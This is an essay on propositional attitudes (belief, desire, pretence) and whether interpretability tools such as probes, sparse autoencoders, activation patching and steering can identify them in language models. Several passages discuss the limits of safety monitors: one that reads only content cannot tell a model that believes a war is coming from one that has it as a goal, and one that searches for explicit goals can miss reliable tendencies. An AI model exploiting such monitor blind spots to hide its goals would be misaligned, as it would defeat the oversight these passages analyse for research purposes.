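# Attributing beliefs, desires and pretence to AI systems from their internal representations

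## Belief, desire and pretence, and what can be read inside a network

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where a subject S has some attitude A towards a proposition P. The proposition is the state's content, or what the state represents. The attitude type is the way the subject holds that content, and people can hold the same content in many ways.

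People can have the same content in mind, such as that a door is locked, and act differently depending on their attitude to it, so the content alone is not enough to predict what they will do. Someone who believes the door is locked, and needs to get through, looks for the key. Someone who wants it to be locked tries the handle, and turns the key if the door opens. A safety officer planning for a fire may suppose that it is locked, conclude that everybody on the floor would have to leave by the other stairs, and then walk out through that same door. A father playing prisoners with his daughter rattles the handle and pretends that the door is locked, but opens it to answer the telephone when it rings.

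People also draw much the same inferences from a content whether they believe it or only pretend that it is true. The psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. When one cup tipped over, the children treated that cup as empty and the others as full, as they would with real tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) discusses this experiment alongside what the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler calls quarantining, which means that the effects of the pretended content stay inside the game. Children at such a party do not expect the table to be wet. Imagining something does sometimes affect real behaviour, as when a person who has just imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door.

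So we have to identify the type of attitude by what causes a state and what the state causes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs typically arise from evidence and change with it. They lead people to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true, and people take them for granted when deliberating. The safety officer's supposition isn't a belief, because she adopted it at will rather than in response to evidence. The father's pretence is harder to distinguish from belief, because he rattles the handle as a prisoner would. Philosophers disagree about whether imagining drives such play directly, as a belief drives action, or indirectly.

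Acceptance is also similar to belief. To accept something is to treat it as settled for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, someone about to climb a ladder believes it is stable but does not accept this until she has checked, because so much depends on it.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate belief from desire by direction of fit. A belief is meant to match the world, whereas the world is meant to match a desire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is as the subject believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the subject wants it.

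The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 described a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, whereas if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what the shopper did. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains the difference by how each man corrects his mistake. The detective changes his list, and the shopper changes what is in the basket.

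Testing a machine for beliefs requires something more precise than this picture. Michael Smith offered a version in 1994 that depends only on what the states do. Roughly, a belief that p tends to disappear when the subject has a perception that not-p, whereas a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose the subject to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001) give counterexamples in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A driver on a hot day sees what looks like a puddle but still believes the road is dry, because she knows such appearances mislead. A fair-weather fan stops wanting his team to win once he sees it losing, although on Smith's account only a belief should disappear in this way.

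Requiring that the driver take what she sees as evidence would not save the account. Taking something as evidence already means believing something about it, so the definition of belief would be circular.

Circularity is a serious fault in a definition but a less serious one in a test, because a tester can rely on one belief while checking for another. It still makes testing difficult in practice, including for networks. Suppose a researcher gives a language model the sentence "the door is open" and checks whether some internal state changes. The researcher can conclude little from the result without knowing whether the model treated the sentence as news, as a line in a story or as a user's mistake.

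Supposition and pretence also don't fit either direction of fit. If the door turns out to be open, the safety officer has made no error and has no reason to lock it. Even with a method that sorted states perfectly by direction of fit, we would still need another way to recognise hers.

### Standing attitudes, and attitudes that come in degrees

A person who is fast asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this belief dispositional because it is inactive but would become active in the right circumstances. When someone actively judges that Paris is the capital, the attitude is occurrent. The same distinction applies to desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes to work out a system's attitudes from the computational facts about it, and he applies the distinction to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes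 would lie in the activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer while it processes an input, and dispositional attitudes would lie in the weights, which are fixed by training and determine how the network computes those activations.

The correspondence is only rough. If a user writes at the start of a long conversation that the door is locked, the model can use this thousands of words later, although its weights have not changed. The information persists in the text and in activations that the system keeps from earlier words. The distinction is still useful for knowing what a given tool could find, because a tool that reads activations can detect at most what is active at that moment.

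Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains credences in terms of betting. Someone who would pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if a restaurant is open, and nothing if it is closed, has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. But high credence may not be the same as belief. Someone with a ticket in a huge fair lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose and still regard the outcome as unsettled.

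Utility is the corresponding graded form of desire. Chalmers notes that it has no obvious absolute scale, and it may amount to a record of which outcomes the subject prefers to which. Decision theory combines credence and utility in the expected utility of an act, which is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of the credence in each state multiplied by the utility of the act's outcome in that state.

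Suppose a woman on her way to work would lose 2 units of utility by walking back to check her front door, and 100 by leaving it unlocked. If her credence that she locked it is 0.95, her expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so she walks back. If her credence is 0.99, the expected loss is 1, so she goes on to work. But if her credence is 0.95 and she owns so little that she would lose only 20 units by leaving the door unlocked, the expected loss is also 1, and she makes the same choice. An observer who sees her go on to work cannot tell whether she is confident that she locked the door or has little to lose.

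### From text to the next word

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the token's running vector, which engineers call the residual stream. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

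The weights come from training on a very large body of text. At each position, training compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The trained network can continue almost any document, including a news report, a novel or a fraudulent letter.

Developers then train the network further to turn it into an assistant. They give it examples of good replies to users, and they use reinforcement learning, in which people, other models or automatic checks grade the network's replies and training makes highly graded replies more likely. This gives the network a persona, a character whose speech and conduct it produces by default. The network can still produce other characters, so the assistant will write a jailer's lines if a user wants a play about a prison.

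A network's probability for the next token is not in itself a credence. After "the prisoner tried the handle, but the door was", a network may give "locked" a very high probability because of how such stories usually go, even if the text describes no actual door. The sentence "the door is locked" in a model's output may be a report, a premise that the user asked it to assume, or a line of dialogue. The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer could help to interpret such outputs, but Chalmers warns that it often misdescribes the model's internal process and is likely to leave out important attitudes. Researchers are therefore interested in examining the activations themselves.

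### Four tools

The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. It takes in the activation vector h from one layer and gives out a number between 0 and 1:

probability = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a vector of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h measures how far the activations extend along the direction w. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe for the locked door, a researcher would collect many texts, label each one according to whether its door is locked, run them through the network, record h, and fit w and b until the outputs agree with the labels. She would then test the probe on texts that were not used in training. Belinda Li and colleagues did something similar in 2021, using probes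 on a network that had processed sentences such as "The key is in the chest" to determine whether the network represented the chest as containing the key.

Unlike a probe, which detects only what it was trained to detect, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate two-layer network trained to reproduce an activation vector while very few units in its middle layer are active at once. Each middle unit has its own direction in the original activation space, and researchers call these units features. The useful output is the short list of features active at a given token.

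Researchers, or another model, then inspect the texts that activate a feature and give it a name. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a leading model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but Claude did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable.

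Feature names can also mislead. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without representing flattery. Chalmers allows that some features might correspond to attitudes, such as uncertainty, though at the start of 2025 he found no clear sign in published work that autoencoders pick out goals.

Activation patching uses two runs of the same network to measure how much the activations at a chosen location matter to the answer. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 on GPT-J, which is tiny by present standards. They first ran the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it produced "Paris". They then ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, and it no longer did. Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time and recorded where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer, where an effect is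 expected, certain activations in a middle layer made the most difference.

Retraining that layer to produce "Rome" also led the model to advise people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. But the model did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both, so it is doubtful that the edit gave the model a new belief in any full sense.

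Steering changes a network's behaviour by replacing an activation h with h + αv while the network runs, where v is a direction and α is the strength of the change. When Templeton and colleagues amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

Patching and steering are interventions in which the researcher changes internal activations and observes what else changes. Probing only reads the activations, which limits what it can establish. A successful probe shows that h contains enough information for the probe to recover the property, but it does not show that the network's later layers use that information. Similarly, an engineer could in principle work out a room's temperature from the slight expansion of a thermostat's plastic casing, even though the thermostat does not use that expansion to control the boiler.

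In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a network they had trained to play the board game Othello used the information their probes found in it. The probes could recover from the activations which tiles were on which squares. The researchers then altered the activations so that, according to the probe, a black tile on square e4 became white, and the network made moves that suited a white tile. A result like this is good evidence that the network uses the representation to choose its moves, though interventions can also mislead, since a large enough change to the activations may put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce.

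It is much less clear what the result implies about the attitude. A player who only supposed that e4 was white, to think through a variation, would pick the same moves as one who believed it. The Golden Gate result has the same gap, since a system might keep talking about a bridge because it believes something about it, wants to discuss it or is playing a character obsessed with it. Training a probe directly on the attitude type is not easy either, because it would require examples labelled as belief, desire or pretence, and so some independent way of knowing which was which. Chalmers raises this problem for goals.

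Interventions may help distinguish a belief from a desire with the same content, because the two should affect behaviour differently. Strengthening a belief that the door is locked should make an agent that needs to get through fetch the key, while strengthening a desire that it be locked should make the agent lock the door. It is unclear whether these tools can reveal the type of attitude or only the content that several attitudes share.

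A model that believes a war is coming may warn people about it, while a model that has the war as a goal may help to start it. A safety monitor that could read only the content, which is the same in both models, would be unable to tell them apart.

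## Fodor's account: an attitude is a relation to a representation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave an influential explanation of how someone can hold the same content in many ways. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he argued that his account vindicates the core of everyday psychology while treating people as physical things. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he proposed that to have an attitude is to stand in some relation to a representation in one's own mind. The proposal comes to this schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* also discusses:

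X has attitude A to p if and only if X bears the relation A* to some mental representation that means that p.

The asterisk distinguishes the psychological relation from the ordinary attitude it underlies. A woman believes that her front door is locked if she believes* a representation that means that the door is locked. If she wants the door to be locked, she desires* a representation with the same meaning.

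Fodor had defended the main idea since "Propositional Attitudes" (1978). Protevi (2016), in teaching notes on that paper, lists five conditions that Fodor set for any theory of the attitudes. The theory had to treat attitudes as relations, explain why verbs of thinking work so much like verbs of saying, and explain how someone can believe that the evening star is beautiful and the morning star ugly, though they are the same planet. It also had to treat what people believe as having a logical form, and fit what psychologists were learning about mental processes. On an earlier theory, which Fodor attributed to Rudolf Carnap, a belief relates a person to a sentence that she is disposed to utter. That theory has trouble with animals, which utter no sentences, and with infants, who seem to need attitudes in order to learn their first language. Fodor held instead that a belief relates a person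 to a sentence in an internal language that nobody speaks.

Fodor separated the attitudes more explicitly in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs from thinking that Sam is melancholy because the two representations have different contents. Thinking, hoping, supposing, doubting and pretending that Marvin is melancholy differ because the thinker stands in different relations to the representation. Fodor called content and relation the psychologist's "two degrees of freedom". He doubted that a serious psychology could manage with fewer, and thought anyone who wanted more would have to argue for them.

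The schema does not cover everything that people call a belief. Most people believe there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few have ever considered the question, and it is implausible that they all already had a representation of the answer. Fodor therefore restricted the schema to attitudes that act as causes in someone's thinking. The belief about Jupiter needs no representation until the question comes up. If the same is true of neural networks, some of their beliefs may have no explicit representation, even in the weights, until a prompt raises the question.

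### Meaning and computation are common to all attitudes

On Fodor's schema, a belief that p and a desire that p both involve a representation that means that p, so nobody could tell them apart by meaning alone.

Knowing that a state takes part in computation does not identify its type either. Fodor held that mental processes in general are computational. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, explains that under the schema each attitude must then have its own computational relation, which no other attitude shares. We can infer from Fodor's premises that a researcher who learns only that a system computes with a representation has not learned whether the system believes*, desires* or supposes* it.

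The particular relation still has to be explained. Philosophers often describe it using Stephen Schiffer's 1981 phrase "belief box". To believe* a representation is to have it in one's belief box, and to desire* it is to have it in one's desire box. But this only names the relation. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describes the belief box as a blanket term for whatever computational role beliefs turn out to have. Fodor's schema would therefore still hold even if psychologists discovered that beliefs had quite different causes and effects from those usually attributed to them.

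Fodor was not writing about language models, so we have to infer what his account implies for interpretability. It explains why the Othello experiment did not settle which attitude the network had. The probes and interventions gave good evidence that the network had a representation with a particular meaning and used it in computation, but they did not identify the network's relation to that representation.

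Fodor's schema also leaves open whether a system uses the same representation to believe something as to desire it. It requires only that the two representations have the same meaning. An engineer could build a robot that stores its beliefs in one code and its desires in another, and anyone who knew the codes could then tell from a representation whether it belonged to a belief or a desire. A probe trained on the robot's beliefs might miss its desires completely. But researchers cannot assume that a system uses separate codes. In a later passage that Aydede quotes, Fodor says that two instances of the same symbol can differ in their causal roles, because the role depends on more than which symbol it is. In a network like that, a probe could identify the symbol perfectly without indicating its role.

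Looking for the belief box in a particular place may not help. In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich explain that drawing a box in a diagram of the mind means only that certain states share an important cluster of causes and effects. Those states can be far apart in the brain and can differ from one another in systematic ways. By the same reasoning, a network could have a belief box even if no layer or single direction in its activations contained all its beliefs and nothing else.

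### What computation alone cannot distinguish

Fodor's view that the mind is computational implies a limit on what anyone could learn by examining internal states. He argued that computational processes are formal, meaning they respond to something like the shape of a representation, not to whether it is true or what it refers to. For instance, a program that derives "the door is locked" from "the door is locked and the window is open" only has to detect the pattern "P and Q" and copy out P. Fodor called the requirement that mental processes be formal the formality condition, though he admitted he could explain "formal" only by metaphor.

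Fodor's main reason for accepting the condition was that people's behaviour depends on how they represent things. Suppose that John wants to meet a certain girl, who lives next door. He is likely to call on his neighbour if he thinks of her as the girl next door, but not if he believes that the girl he wants to meet is in Latvia. So to predict what John will do, a psychologist needs to know which representation he has. Fodor thought that representations could differ in their effects only by differing in form, and he inferred that if one person has two beliefs with different contents, the representations must differ in form as well. This is encouraging for interpretability, because it suggests that a network's internal state would differ depending on whether it believed the door was locked or open.

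Knowledge differs from belief because nobody can know that a door is locked if it is unlocked. Suppose two guards each lock a door and walk away, with exactly the same computations taking place in their heads. A thief then picks the second guard's lock. The first guard still knows that his door is locked, while the second now has a false belief, but nothing inside them distinguishes the two states. Fodor concluded that, under the formality condition, there could be a psychology of belief but not of knowledge. He also ruled out a psychology of perception, because people cannot see what is not there. Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, but the same computations could have taken place if he had seen a real one. Similarly, a tool that reads only a network's activations might show that the network believes a door is locked, but someone would have to check the door to find out whether the network knows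 it.

Fodor's example from artificial intelligence was a program by Terry Winograd that operated in a simple simulated world of blocks. It could arrange the blocks on request, report what it perceived and remembered, devise plans, and discuss all this more or less in English. There were no physical blocks, but the programmer had arranged for the machine's memory to contain the data it would have contained if there had been. Fodor called the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He concluded that all its beliefs were false and that this made no difference to how it ran.

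Fodor attributes false beliefs, not pretence, to Winograd's program, even though the program's world is imaginary. If he is right, nobody could detect pretence in a system just by finding representations that don't match the world. The father who plays prisoners with his daughter also has a more accurate view of the door, which he uses when the telephone rings. As Fodor describes it, the program had no second view of its surroundings to use in this way.

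The example also raises a difficulty about content. Fodor imagined a machine that answers a question about baseball by printing "Robin Roberts, who won 28". He argued that the machine has not referred to Roberts, because it has no access to the programmer's interpretation of those words. Fodor supposed that a person's thought is about Roberts because of how the person and Roberts are causally situated in the world.

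If so, attitude types may be easier to identify from a network's internals than contents, even though interpretability researchers' tools seem to recover contents more easily. On Fodor's account, the relation that makes a state a belief or a desire is computational, so someone with complete access to a network's computation would in principle have everything needed to identify it. The content depends partly on things outside the network. Researchers who use probes supply that outside connection themselves when they label texts by what the texts are about, which may be why the content seems so easy to read.

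### A chess program that brings its queen out early

In a 1977 review of Fodor's earlier book *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that a system can have an attitude without any explicit representation of its content. He had heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

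A chess program might choose its moves by counting how many moves each resulting position would leave open to it. A queen that has come out usually has more moves than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring it out. But the program only compares numbers of moves, and has no step that evaluates whether to bring out the queen early.

Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules a system uses to manipulate them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a system must represent a rule explicitly only if consulting the rule is one of the steps that cause the system's behavior. The chess program represents positions on the board, and perhaps some rules for handling pieces. It never consults a rule about bringing its queen out early, so Fodor's account does not require it to represent one.

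This reply protects the account from Dennett's example, but it means that some true and useful predictions about a system will match nothing the system represents. It also leaves open which type of attitude to attribute. People could say just as naturally that the program wants its queen out early, and nothing in Fodor's account makes one description more accurate than the other, because the program has no such representation to believe* or desire*.

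A safety monitor that looked only for explicit goals would find none about the queen in such a program, but the program would still bring its queen out. So when researchers search a network for a goal and find nothing, the result is evidence against an explicit representation of that goal, but not against a reliable tendency to act as though the network had it.

### Is pretending a relation of its own?

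Fodor listed pretending among the relations a person can have to a representation. Researchers who study children's play disagree about whether it belongs there, although they accept much of the same evidence. At Leslie's pretend tea party, for example, all ten two-year-olds identified the overturned cup as the empty one, although they knew both cups were empty.

Nichols and Stich give pretence its own box, the Possible World Box. It contains representations of what the world would be like on some assumption, which the person need not believe or want to be true. When a child starts a pretend tea party, her mind puts "We are going to have a tea party" into the box, together with everything she believes. A mechanism called the UpDater then removes or alters whatever conflicts with the premise. People need such a mechanism anyway, because they constantly have to revise their beliefs. Stich,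 for example, had to revise a great many when he heard that President Kennedy had been killed.

The representations in the Possible World Box are in the same code as beliefs, and the same inference mechanism works on both. So when the experimenter turns over the green cup, the child infers that it is empty, as she would if there had been real tea in it. Nichols and Stich explain why she acts on this by appealing to an ordinary desire to behave more or less as she would if she were at a tea party. She uses the contents of the box to work out how.

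Their evidence is that inferences in play are orderly and that players do not confuse the game with reality. They found the same pattern when they asked ten college students to act out various scenes. In one scene, a student playing a cashier took $20 in toy money for an order of $4.85 and correctly gave $15.15 in change. None of the students said they had ever thought they were really in a restaurant.

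Children also add things to pretend play that don't follow from its premise. A three-year-old who was pretending to be a cat lay down and said he was a dead cat because he "got shooted". Nichols and Stich attribute such inventions to a mechanism they call the Script Elaborator, but they don't explain in detail how it works. The boxes are also not completely separate. When a four-year-old suggested pretending that a monster was coming, her friend refused because it was too scary. The pretence would not have made him believe in the monster, but he apparently expected it to frighten him.

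Leslie (2002), in *Pretense and Representation Revisited*, agrees that whether someone believes or desires something depends on how their mind processes a representation of it. But he denies that pretending has a processing mode of its own. On his theory, a child pretends by using the concept PRETEND in a representation such as *I PRETEND "this empty cup contains tea"*, so pretending differs from believing in what the child represents.

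Leslie's main evidence is about timing. Children have beliefs long before they can have beliefs about other people's beliefs, an ability most researchers think they acquire between the ages of two and four. If pretending were also a processing mode, we might expect a similar period in which children pretended by themselves but did not recognise pretence in others. Leslie instead finds that both abilities appear at about 22 to 24 months, which he explains by supposing that both depend on the same concept. He adds that pretending, unlike believing, is done deliberately and knowingly. A deliberate action requires a representation of its goal, so someone who deliberately pretends must represent pretending.

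Leslie also found that two-year-olds readily pretend that an empty cup is empty, and then pretend to fill it. A pretender can therefore believe exactly what she is pretending, so a test that looked for conflicts between a system's beliefs and its behaviour would miss some cases of pretence.

Leslie's theory and Nichols and Stich's are more similar than they look. In Leslie's formula, quotation marks show that a representation is decoupled, meaning that the mind has detached it from its normal effects. Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, point out that marking a representation this way is another notation for putting it in a separate box, as Nichols and Stich do. The substantive disagreement is over whether pretenders also need the concept PRETEND.

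The timing does not settle this dispute, because two abilities can appear together without having the same basis. Leslie acknowledges this but thinks it simpler to explain both with one concept. An experiment by Angeline Lillard suggests that even four-year-olds do not think of pretending as a state of mind. She told them about a troll called Moe, who was hopping up and down but did not know what a kangaroo was. Most of them said that he was pretending to be a kangaroo. Leslie's answer is that children can have the concept of pretending without knowing that pretending is a mental state, which he doubts that two-year-olds know.

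Nichols and Stich proposed instead that a child recognises pretence when she sees someone behaving in a way that would be appropriate if something were so. Ori Friedman and Leslie objected in 2007 that this is both too broad and too narrow. A man who opens an umbrella against the sun is behaving appropriately for rain, but he isn't pretending that it is raining. And the boy who said that he was a dead cat was clearly pretending, although dead cats do not talk. Stich and Tarzia found the objection persuasive and proposed a new theory, in which children understand pretence as a kind of game. They also argue that Leslie posits an innate concept without explaining how it enables children to recognise pretence or to know what to do when they pretend.

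Langland-Hassan, in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*, tries to explain pretence without the separate box or the concept. On his theory, a child who pretends uses only ordinary beliefs and desires. At the tea party, she sees from the experimenter's knowing looks and exaggerated movements that a game has started, and she wants to play. She believes that if he had really poured tea into the cups, both would now be full, so she concludes that she should act as if they were. She also believes that liquid spills out of overturned cups, so when he turns over the green cup, she infers that if both had contained tea, the green one would now be empty and the other still full, and she points accordingly.

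She only has to represent that the other cup would be full if certain things had happened, never that it is full. This is consistent with the cup's being empty, so it doesn't contradict her beliefs and doesn't need to be quarantined from them. Langland-Hassan compares pretending with insinuating. A man can insinuate that the governor is a crook without having an insinuation box that contains that thought.

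Langland-Hassan's strongest argument is that Nichols and Stich already need all of these materials. On their theory, the pretender must have general beliefs about tea parties before the Possible World Box can produce anything useful, and she must form beliefs about how she would behave before she can act. He concludes that the box is redundant. A premise in a box, he argues, would have no consequences without general beliefs to combine it with, and someone who has those beliefs can apply them directly. He therefore rejects the objection that people need a box to work out consequences they have never considered.

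This shows that the Possible World Box is not sufficient for pretence, but it is weaker as an argument that the box is unnecessary, since minds can contain redundant mechanisms. The theory also requires two-year-olds to reason about what would have happened if things had been different, but the studies Langland-Hassan cites for this ability are of children aged three and four. He also sets aside other evidence for a separate attitude of imagining, including how imagined events affect people's emotions.

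The table shows how each theory would describe the child when she points to the cup that is still "full", which is blue here.

| Theory | What the child represents about the blue cup |
|---|---|
| Nichols and Stich | In the belief box: it is empty. In the Possible World Box: it is full. |
| Leslie | In the belief box: it is empty, and *I PRETEND "it contains tea"*. |
| Langland-Hassan | In the belief box: it is empty, it would be full if he had poured tea into it, and I should act as if it were full. |

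### What each theory suggests looking for

All three theories predict that the child will point to the same cup, so her choice cannot distinguish between them. Examining the inside of a system might do so. None of these theorists was proposing tests for neural networks, so the predictions below are inferences from their theories.

If a system worked as Nichols and Stich describe, it would use the same code for belief and pretence. A probe trained to detect "the cup is full" in statements the system believed should therefore also respond when the system was pretending that the cup was full. A researcher should be able to find a representation of the cup as empty at the same time. Something else in the system's state would determine how it used each representation. If the researcher could change that without changing the contents of the representations, the system should draw the same inferences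 about the tea as before, but also apply them outside the game. For example, it might warn a newcomer not to knock over the full cup.

Even a successful experiment of this kind would not distinguish pretence from supposition. Nichols and Stich think that people also use the Possible World Box for hypothetical reasoning and for planning what to do if something happens. On their theory, a safety officer who supposes that a door is locked and a father who pretends that it is locked could have the same representation in the same box. Only the father wants to act as if it were locked, so the researcher would also have to look for that desire.

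Leslie's theory suggests looking for a representation of the concept of pretending. It should be active both when the system pretends and when it interprets someone else's pretence, and suppressing it should impair both abilities. Its activity alone would not show that the system was pretending, because the system would presumably also use the concept when summarising a novel about an actor. The researcher would have to show that the representation attributed the pretence to the system itself. A negative result would not refute Leslie's account of children. He presents it as an empirical claim about how humans happen to work, and he says that another creature might have a special processing mode for pretence without having the concept.

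A system that fits Langland-Hassan's theory would represent what follows from the premise only in conditional form. This would be difficult to detect with a probe, because "if he had poured tea, the cup would be full" contains "the cup is full", and the probe might respond to that part alone. Langland-Hassan holds that having a proposition as part of a belief is not the same as believing it. To tell his theory from Nichols and Stich's, a researcher would have to check whether "the cup is full" also occurs on its own. She could disrupt the representation of the condition, "if he had poured tea", after the system had reached its conclusion. If the system could still reason from a full cup within the game, that would favour Nichols and Stich.

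Only Nichols and Stich's theory fits Fodor's schema as it stands. The schema requires a pretender to have a special relation, pretend*, to a representation that means that the cup is full. On Leslie's theory, the child believes* a representation that means that she is pretending that the cup is full. On Langland-Hassan's, she believes* one that means that the cup would be full if something else had happened. If either of these two theories is true of a system, the contents of its representations distinguish pretending from believing, and a tool that could read those contents in full might detect pretence. The tool's user would still need some way to identify belief, because a system could represent "I am pretending" without believing it, for example while writing a confession for a character in a play.

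## The view that behaviour settles the attitude

Fodor's account still needs an explanation of what believing* is. Many philosophers think people have the beliefs and desires they do because of how they act and would act. On this view, people's inner workings matter only because they produce the action, so it is a mistake to look for the explanation inside the system.

Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known version of this view in 1984, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies it to artificial systems. Stalnaker defined belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone desires that P if she tends to do things that would make P true, provided that her beliefs were true. She believes that P if she tends to do things that would satisfy her desires, provided that P and her other beliefs were true. For example, suppose a woman wants to get inside her house and takes out her key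 at the front door. This would get her inside if the door were locked, and her readiness to do it is part of what it is for her to believe that the door is locked.

Each definition mentions the other attitude, so an observer cannot work out the woman's beliefs first and her desires afterwards. The observer has to find a whole set of beliefs and desires that together make sense of what she would do.

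This view, called dispositionalism, can separate pretence from belief because it takes into account what people would do in circumstances that never arise. The father who plays prisoners would drop the act if the telephone rang. On this view, someone who would keep up the act in every possible circumstance would not be pretending. Developers can test a language model in thousands of situations but not in all of them, so they might never try a situation in which its behaviour would show that it was only pretending.

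Dispositionalists can also account for beliefs that people have never considered. Someone who has never thought about elephants on Jupiter would still say there were none if asked, and would turn down a bet that there were. Likewise, the chess program that tends to bring its queen out early can have an attitude about its queen that it does not represent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if advanced aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. They use the example against the idea that belief requires experience, but it also counts against requiring any particular inner machinery, since we wouldn't need to examine the aliens' insides to know this. Some dispositionalists do give experience a role. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief includes dispositions to feel things, such as surprise, as well as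 to act and reason, and that a system with only some of these dispositions is a borderline believer.

### Interpreting a stranger from scratch

Interpretationism is the closely related view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make sense for someone who has them. Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed it by imagining a radical interpreter, who has to work out a stranger's attitudes without knowing any of them in advance. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the stranger Karla in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*.

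Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts about Karla, including how she would move in any situation, but at first he doesn't know which movements are attempts to do what. He relies on platitudes of everyday psychology, such as that injury typically causes pain and that pain typically causes aversion. He also has to choose beliefs and desires on which Karla's conduct maximises her expected utility. Lewis uses the interpreter as a vivid way to ask which facts make it true that Karla believes one thing and not another, not as a procedure for psychologists.

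Davidson's interpreter begins with what Karla says. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that the interpreter cannot assume detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs, and so must work out her beliefs and the meanings of her sentences together. If Karla assents to a sentence whenever it rains, she may mean that it is raining, or she may mean that it is dry and be wrong every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer meanings that make most of the sentences Karla accepts true. In later work, he started from her preferences about which sentences should be true.

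Lewis starts from physical facts alone, whereas Davidson starts from an attitude that an interpreter can supposedly identify without knowing what the speaker's sentences mean. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that Lewis says little about how to get from movements to preferences.

Language models fit neither starting point neatly. A chatbot produces many sentences, but it is unclear whether it holds them true, because it would produce many of the same sentences for a character in a play. Lewis's interpreter would know the chatbot's weights and activations, since these are physical facts, so he could check which internal state had the causes and effects that everyday psychology gives to belief. This method is much closer to Fodor's than the label "interpretationism" suggests.

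Daniel Dennett's version requires less of the interpreter. In what he called the intentional stance, the interpreter treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess program cannot follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. If such predictions work well, Dennett held, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He also required the attitudes to explain the system better than treating it as a mere artefact would. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the boiler by supposing that it "wants" the room warmer, but in his view this adds nothing to explaining the thermostat as an artefact.

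### A change of mind that nobody could notice

In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz argues that hidden representations could not settle which attitudes a creature has. He imagines a hominid without language. Scientists repeatedly show her two coloured chips. She gets cheese if she presses a button when the colours differ, and a shock if she presses it when they match. When they show her a red chip and a green chip, she presses the button.

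On Fodor's theory, her belief box contains representations that mean "the colours are different" and "if I press when they are different, I will get cheese". On the last trial, a malfunction replaces these with representations that mean "the colours are the same" and "if I press when they are the same, I will get cheese". The two errors cancel out, so she presses as before. Pautz stipulates that her experience of the colours and what she would do in any other circumstances also stay the same.

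If any representations that combine to produce action in this way count as beliefs and desires, the hominid now believes that red and green look the same, though nothing she could notice has changed. Pautz calls this secret scrambling. Fodor's defenders could avoid it by requiring, for instance, that a belief not flatly contradict the believer's experience. But then the hominid has no belief about the colours during the malfunction, even though she is looking at them and acting on what she sees. Pautz calls this secret losing, and adds that such a requirement would exclude the mad beliefs that real people sometimes have. He concludes that belief and desire depend on "surface-level" facts, such as experiences and dispositions to act.

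The argument depends on intuition, and Pautz expects that Fodor would have accepted secret scrambling. Fodor welcomed the conclusion that people can believe arbitrarily mad things. The example also assumes that a representation keeps its meaning when it occurs in the wrong circumstances. Fodor thought this had to be true for people to be able to make mistakes.

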